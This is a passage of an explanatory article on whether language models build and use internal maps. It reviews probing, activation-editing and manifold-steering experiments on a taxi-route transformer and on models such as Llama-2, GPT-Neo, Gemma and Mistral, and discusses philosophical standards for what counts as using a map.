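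The routes used to reconstruct the map typically had a start and goal 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in the training data. When Beckmann and colleagues repeated the test, the model reached its goal on 81 percent of rides and made an illegal move on 8.5 percent. More than half of the illegal moves came after at least 60 moves, with the goal still at least 20 moves away. Such situations made up 5.4 percent of the test but 0.1 percent of the training data.

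To test this explanation, the researchers edited the activations just before an illegal move. Removing the interference while keeping the true position signal cut the probability of illegal moves by 63 to 90 percent, depending on the type of failure. They also reproduced the failures by weakening the signal and adding noise on rides that had been going well.

In a further experiment, they strengthened the direction for the true intersection after every move.

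| Test | Normal model | With position signal strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Rides with no illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Detour rides that reach the goal | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 |

The edit removed about two-thirds of the rides with illegal moves, which is strong evidence that many of them occurred because the model lost track of its position, rather than because its map was false. But it removed only about a quarter of the detour failures and a third of the compression failures. The results show what the model can do when researchers supply the true position, but they don't show that it can produce a clearer position signal by itself.

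Beckmann and colleagues also question what the compression test measures. In all 146 pairs they inspected, the activations identified the correct shared intersection after both routes, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. When they kept 60 pairs of routes fixed and changed only the destination, the score was 0.983 for destinations 1 to 4 moves away and 0.167 for those 61 to 99 moves away. A low score therefore seems to reflect mistakes later in the ride rather than a failure to recognise that two routes have led to the same place.

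A model can also navigate better without having a clearly better map. One of Teoh and colleagues' smaller models, trained in the ordinary way, scores roughly the same as the large model for intersections and somewhat lower for streets. But in the test with distant goals, its activations pointed to the wrong intersection at 0.56 percent of steps, compared with 1.52 percent for the large model. It also reached the goal on 77.5 percent of detour rides, compared with 63.1 percent. The smaller model trained on the same data for six passes instead of one, which may explain the difference.

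### What remains of the original criticism

Beckmann and colleagues' results undermine the claim that the random-walk model has an incoherent street map, but not the finding that it navigates unreliably. Vafa and colleagues judge whether a model has recovered a map by which routes it accepts and rejects. By that standard, a model that loses track of its location still hasn't recovered the map.

The criticism also holds up much better for the models trained on shortest paths, which did far worse on the same internal measures.

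| Measure | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections decoded with at least 90% accuracy | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where teleportation works in most scenes | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
| Next intersection found by the probes | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Intersections with exactly the right legal moves | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% |
| Median error when steering the compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |
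| Rides with no illegal move | 71.7% | 74.7% | 91.5% |
| Detour rides that reach the goal | 0.0% | 0.2% | 63.1% |

The two shortest-path models track direction but represent the streets poorly. This could be enough for familiar kinds of trips, since a model that heads towards the goal and has learned common sequences of turns will often find a good route, but it helps little after a detour. Quanta Magazine's description of "bags of heuristics" seems to fit these two models better than it fits the random-walk model.

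The kind of route is a likely cause of the gap. Random walks include turns that a sensible driver wouldn't take, so a model has to learn where those turns lead. The amount of training data doesn't explain the gap, since the noisy shortest-path model processed about 8.4 billion tokens over five passes, while the random-walk model processed only 4.7 billion in one.

The first row of the table may exaggerate the gap, however, because its result depends on how the researchers decoded the intersections. In a separate experiment on the shortest-path model, a trained linear probe identified the current intersection 92.3 percent of the time, compared with 53.9 percent for the method based on averages. But teleportation succeeded in only 20.5 percent of scenes with the probe's directions, versus 35.5 percent with the averages. The model's activations contain the taxi's position, but neither method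 found directions that reliably control the taxi's next move.

In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) tried to improve shortest-path models by changing the training objective. Their best model learned to predict eight moves ahead and to match its own later activations. A probe could identify the current intersection 96.7 percent of the time, up from 92.6 percent with ordinary training. The compression score rose only from 0.108 to 0.143, and distinction recall stayed at about 0.2. When 1 percent of moves were random detours, more than a quarter of the improved model's routes still failed.

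## Whether models use the layout

In the Manhattan model, changing the taxi's represented position changed the next move. Researchers have tried only a few such edits on models trained on general text, and most of those models are several years old.

### What counts as using a map

Williams's standard that a system must use its map comes partly from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. Shea's 2014 example of an unused match is the colour of neurons. Someone could perhaps pair a person's neurons with nearby objects so that slight differences in the neurons' colour mirror some relation among the objects. But nothing in the brain responds to a neuron's colour, so the match can't affect what the person does.

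One of Williams's two requirements for exploitation is that later processing responds to the relations within the structure. For a map, this means responding to where the activation for Paris lies relative to the one for Tokyo, not just to each activation separately. A post on The Brains Blog likewise holds that something is a structural representation only if computations act directly on these relations.

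The other requirement is that the model's success depends on how well the structure matches the world. Distances between a frog's brain states might happen to match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, and the frog's brain might even respond to the distances between its states. The match with the asteroids still wouldn't explain how the frog catches flies.

What counts as success depends on how developers trained the model. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków, but most people kept writing that the capital was Warsaw. A model trained only to predict text would still succeed by answering "Warsaw", while a model later trained on human ratings of accuracy would not. A map is therefore useful to the text predictor only if it helps predict what people write, including their mistakes.

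Li and colleagues give a more mathematical definition, under which a network uses a world model if its computation "factors through" the state of the world. For cities, this would mean that the computation has two steps:

text → positions of the cities → answer

The second step needs only the positions from the text. Li and colleagues add conditions to ensure that the world model isn't a trivial consequence of the data or the task. For example, recovering coordinates that the prompt already states would be trivial.

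### Space neurons in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark made an early attempt in 2023 to show that Llama-2 uses the layout. Each layer's feed-forward part contains thousands of neurons, and each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, then adds its own fixed direction to the residual stream, scaled according to that sum. Gurnee and Tegmark looked for neurons whose input or output weights pointed in nearly the same direction as their probes, and found some whose weights worked as rough probes by themselves.

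These neurons were trained only on next-token prediction, without the coordinates used to train a probe. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore consider them very strong evidence that the model uses spatial features. The neurons do suggest that the model reads or writes something correlated with location, but that could be a label such as "tropical".

They also switched off two space neurons in layer 20 of Llama-2-7B, one at a time, while the model processed Wikipedia articles. For each neuron, they listed the ten tokens whose loss increased most. For one neuron, all ten came from descriptions of climate, such as the code for a tropical savanna. For the other, most were "Europe" or the start of a phrase such as "Southern Europe", and two were years in passages about football. The largest increase in loss was 2.1. Assuming natural logarithms, this means the probability of the correct token fell to about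 an eighth of its normal value.

These are the ten worst cases for each neuron, and Gurnee and Tegmark don't report what happens when they switch off random neurons instead. The results could equally come from neurons that track "tropical climate" or "European" rather than coordinates. A stronger test would set a space neuron to a range of values and check whether the model's answers move gradually across the map. Gurnee and Tegmark did this only for a neuron that tracks time. Adjusting its value could change the decade the model gave for a song, a film and a book. They compared this effect with that of nine other neurons in the same layer.

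### Moving cities in GPT-Neo

Chen and colleagues edited the representations of cities directly, also in 2023. They used the version of GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion parameters, which was already small for its time. They trained a probe to predict coordinates, then changed the activation at a city's name in layer 12 by repeating the step

h ← h − ∂L/∂h

where L is the probe's error. Each step moves the activation h in the direction that reduces the error fastest. After 80 steps, they let the model complete a sentence saying which country the city is in. They also ran the steps in reverse, to make the probe's error larger.

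| Edit | Change in accuracy | Change in top-five accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the true coordinates | +0.18 points | +0.35 points |
| Away from the true coordinates | −49.6 points | −69.8 points |

Correcting the coordinates that the probe reads produced a statistically significant but tiny improvement. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already close to its best. However, the second edit lowered accuracy by 49.6 points to nearly zero, so the unedited model must have been wrong about half the time and had plenty of room to improve.

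The collapse in the other direction is less informative than it looks, because the reversed steps can increase the error without limit. With a linear probe and squared error, each step away from the truth makes the next one larger. Even if each step increased the error by 10 percent, 80 steps would multiply it by about 2,000. The activation could then be unlike anything the model produces from real text, and the model might fail because the edit damaged the activation in general.

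A control with random changes of the same size would help rule this out. Chen and colleagues report random changes only for a separate task, in which a classifier they trained predicted the country from GPT-Neo's last layer. Random changes had no effect on that task.

In their most direct test, they used the same classifier and moved Tokyo to the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but not enough to change the classifier's answer. The classifier is also not part of GPT-Neo, so the residual stream could carry the new coordinates to it even if the model never used them.

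Williams sees the study as a step towards the right kind of experiment, but points out that it tested only one candidate structure. The model might instead depend on which words appear together, which also partly matches geography. To separate the two, researchers could move London to its true distance from New York in one edit, and to the distance implied by word statistics in another. The edit that improves the model's predictions more should indicate which structure it uses.

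### Which city is farther north?

Rome is slightly farther north than New York. A model could correctly answer which city is farther north because its training text mentioned this surprising fact, without using the cities' latitudes, even if those latitudes could be read from its activations.

Such a model would meet none of the standards above. Changing Rome's latitude in the activations wouldn't change the answer, so later processing isn't sensitive to the map, and a more accurate map wouldn't produce more correct answers. The model would fail Li and colleagues' definition because it would compute the answer without using the positions, even though the answer agrees with them.

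A model could answer a few famous questions correctly either by memorising the answers or by comparing latitudes. But it can't have memorised an answer for each of the roughly 783 million possible pairs of places in Gurnee and Tegmark's world list, so high accuracy on random pairs would show that it combines separate information about the two places. That information could still be a memorised latitude for each place. The model could write down both latitudes and compare the digits without using a layout.

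El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, tested whether an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters could compare places by latitude. With the best prompt, the model gave a place's latitude correctly to the whole degree 72 percent of the time. The researchers kept the places it knew and asked which of two was farther north. Even with the best of ten prompts, the model was right only 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. On the equivalent comparison of birth years, it was right about 76 percent of the time.

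Yet latitude could be predicted from the activations at the places' names, with an R² above 0.8. El-Shangiti and colleagues used partial least squares, a relative of PCA that finds the directions that vary most closely with a known quantity. They then shifted the activation for the second place along the main latitude direction and counted how many answers changed. For birth and death years, this kind of shift changed many more answers than a shift in a random direction. For latitude the difference was much smaller, and they suggest that the direction may not matter for this property.

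The test was unlikely to detect a map in use, so this result is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use its map. If the model knew the answer to 12 percent of the questions and guessed the rest, it would score 56 percent, and only about a fifth of its correct answers would reflect knowledge. El-Shangiti and colleagues studied how the model processed questions it had answered correctly, so most of those answers may have been lucky guesses. They also counted any change of answer, even one in the wrong direction. The result does show that a model can be bad at comparing latitudes even when it can state them and they can be read from its activations.

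Asking for the latitude itself is an easier test. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) studied six numeric properties in Llama 2 13B, including latitude and longitude. Heinzerling and Inui fitted directions in the activations to the model's own answers rather than to the true values. They then shifted the activations for new people and places along these directions by varying amounts, and report that the answers changed accordingly. For example, the model's answer for Karl Popper's birth year moved from 1902 to 1929 and later years as the shift grew.

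These edits show that the model's answers can depend on directions that encode a number, but not that the model uses a layout, because a question about one city's latitude doesn't require relating that city to any other.

### Distances in the prompt

*Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching* (De Sabbata, Baiju and colleagues, 2026) tested a relation between places rather than a single coordinate, using Gemma 2 2B and 249 British towns and cities. One prompt said that a place was "located near the city of" and left the model to name the city. Twenty others replaced "near" with a distance, from five miles to a thousand.

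Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. Here the researchers ran a prompt with a distance, but replaced the outputs of the feed-forward parts in five neighbouring layers with those from the "near" prompt. They measured the effect as

effect = D(distance prompt) − D(patched run)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the probabilities for the next token differ from those after "near". A positive effect means that patching made the model's predictions more like its predictions for "near".

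Patching had a strong effect in the first layers at the token that completes the number, such as "hundred" in "two hundred miles". The effect at "miles" and "from" was weaker and spread over more layers. Longer distances generally produced larger effects, but "a hundred miles" and "a thousand miles" were exceptions, perhaps because people use those phrases loosely.

The experiment locates where the model processes a stated distance. It can't show whether the model uses an internal map, because it keeps the same place name in both prompts and doesn't change that place's represented position. A model could also learn that "near" and "two hundred miles from" lead to different city names without calculating any distances. De Sabbata and colleagues call the results preliminary and note that "near" is one token while each distance takes at least two, so the patched activations don't correspond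 exactly.

### Spatial patterns without edits

An earlier study from the same group, *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero, 2025), looked for geography in the individual numbers of an activation. The researchers gave an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B model the names of 20,343 places in the United Kingdom, Italy and four north-eastern US states. Each prompt was a place and its region, such as "Loughborough, England". They recorded activations at layers 7, 15 and 31 (early, middle and last, counting from zero) and averaged them over the prompt's tokens.

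For each number in the activations, they computed Moran's I, a standard measure of whether neighbouring places have similar values:

I = (n / Σwᵢⱼ) × Σwᵢⱼ(xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

Here xᵢ is the value for place i, x̄ is the average, n is the number of places, and wᵢⱼ gives weight to neighbouring pairs. A value near 0 means no spatial pattern. About 15 percent of the numbers (1,841 of 12,288) had a significant value of at least 0.3 in one or more of the three areas.

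Some of this pattern must come from the prompts. A number that responds to the word "Wales" will be high for every place in Wales, because the average includes that word. But one number in layer 7 also rose steadily from northern to southern Italy, although the Italian prompts named only provinces.

They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer. It had 32,768 features, but 99.53 percent of them never became active for any place. Among the roughly 154 that did, 67 (more than two-fifths) had a clear spatial pattern. One covered the whole of southern Italy, another combined north-eastern Italy with north-western England, and a third picked out large cities. These features show that regional information can be read from the layer, but the study included no edits, so it can't show that the model uses them.

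### What an edit can prove

A successful edit shows that the model's output depends on something the edit changed. To support the claim that the output depends on a city's position, the edit must change the answers that should depend on position and leave the others alone. *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark built partly on cities, measures both. *SAEBench* (2025) gives the example of an edit that makes the model place Paris in Japan but still answer that people in Paris speak French. The city test in *MIB* comes from *RAVEL*.

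*RAVEL* also addresses the problem of unnatural activations, which affects Chen and colleagues' edits. Researchers replace part of an activation with the value that the model computes for another city, such as Tokyo, instead of inventing a new value. With an invented value, the answer can be implausible. When Heinzerling and Inui shifted the model's activation for the German town of Zittau along a direction for population, its answer rose from 40,000 to 7.5 billion, nearly the population of the world. The rank correlation between the size of the shift and the answer was 0.98, so that measure did not reveal the problem.

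Random changes are a useful but undemanding control. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which edits the language a model writes in, compares each edit with a random one of the same length. A random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction the model uses, so the random edit barely changes anything the model uses. For cities, an edit of the same length along a direction for population or fame would be a more demanding control.

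The interpretation of an edit also depends on which token is edited. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in 74.3 percent of cases, shifting an object's position changed the model's description of its location. The researchers made the shift at the last token of the prompt, just before the model names a direction, so the edit may have promoted the word "left" without moving the object in any internal layout.

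A failed edit is even harder to interpret. In El-Shangiti and colleagues' experiment, shifting a birth year worked well in the earlier layers but had no effect in the later ones, probably because the model had already copied the needed information to later tokens. Other parts of the model can also compensate for a change, which is why Heinzerling and Inui spread their edits over a window. A city's position may also be available from another token, such as the name of its region. One failed edit therefore shows only that the model didn't need that direction, at that token and layer, for that question.

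### Steering along a curve

An edit can also fail because it moves the activation in a straight line through a curved layout. Quito and Singapore are almost exactly opposite each other on Earth. If the activations for cities lie on a sphere, the straight line between these two passes almost through the centre, which is equally far from every city. An activation there would represent no particular place, so it would be unclear what the model should answer.

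Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared the two kinds of path. They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and averaged the activations in layer 28 for each answer. They then fitted a smooth curve s through the averages. Between two activations h₀ and h₁, at positions u₀ and u₁ on the curve, the paths are

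straight: (1 − t)h₀ + th₁
curved: s((1 − t)u₀ + tu₁)

where t runs from 0 to 1. They replaced the model's activation with points along each path and recorded the probabilities of the possible answers. On the curved path from Monday to Thursday, the likeliest answer moved through Tuesday and Wednesday. On straight paths, it often jumped between days that aren't adjacent, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any day.

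The table shows how much the answers along each path differed from the model's natural ones, where lower is better. It also shows how closely distances between activations match distances between the model's sets of answer probabilities.

| Task | Straying, curved | Straying, straight | Distance match, curved | Distance match, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
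| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.999 | 0.36 |

*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for activations that represent the average of a distribution of numbers. It reports that straight-line edits take the model's predictions much further from the intended ones than edits along a curve do. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, by Goodfire, the interpretability company that published the code for the experiments by Wurgaft and colleagues, gives a visual example with a small model that predicts images of a car in a valley. Moving the model's activations along a curve makes the car drive smoothly up the hill, while moving them along a straight line produces garbled images or makes the car jump. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* adds that straight-line edits do work when the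 concept lies on a straight line.

However, the orderly answers are weaker evidence for a layout than they seem, because the researchers supplied the order of the days. If a model gave the seven days unrelated activations, all equally far apart, a curve drawn through them in calendar order would still pass close to Tuesday and Wednesday on the way to Thursday, and the model would give those answers in turn. The distance match would also be high, because distances along both curves are sums of steps taken in the same order.

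Wurgaft and colleagues also searched for activations that would produce a smooth sequence of answers. The resulting paths followed the fitted curve better than a straight line did. For weekdays, the R² was 0.77 compared with 0.42. This method doesn't require steering along the curve, but the chosen sequence of answers still follows the calendar.

None of these experiments used real places. The closest used an invented five-by-five grid, which the model learned from a random walk in the prompt. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a curved sheet to the activations and could change the model's horizontal position on the grid while leaving the vertical position nearly the same. Their model only had to continue the walk, which is the task that produced the layout. Lepori and colleagues, however, found that models made little use of such grids for a new task.

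A geographic test could fit a curved surface to the activations for cities outside Africa, then steer the model along the equator on that surface from Quito to Singapore. If the model has a continuous map, its answers about the country should include Gabon and then Kenya along the way. If it has only separate country labels, there would be no reason to expect those answers.
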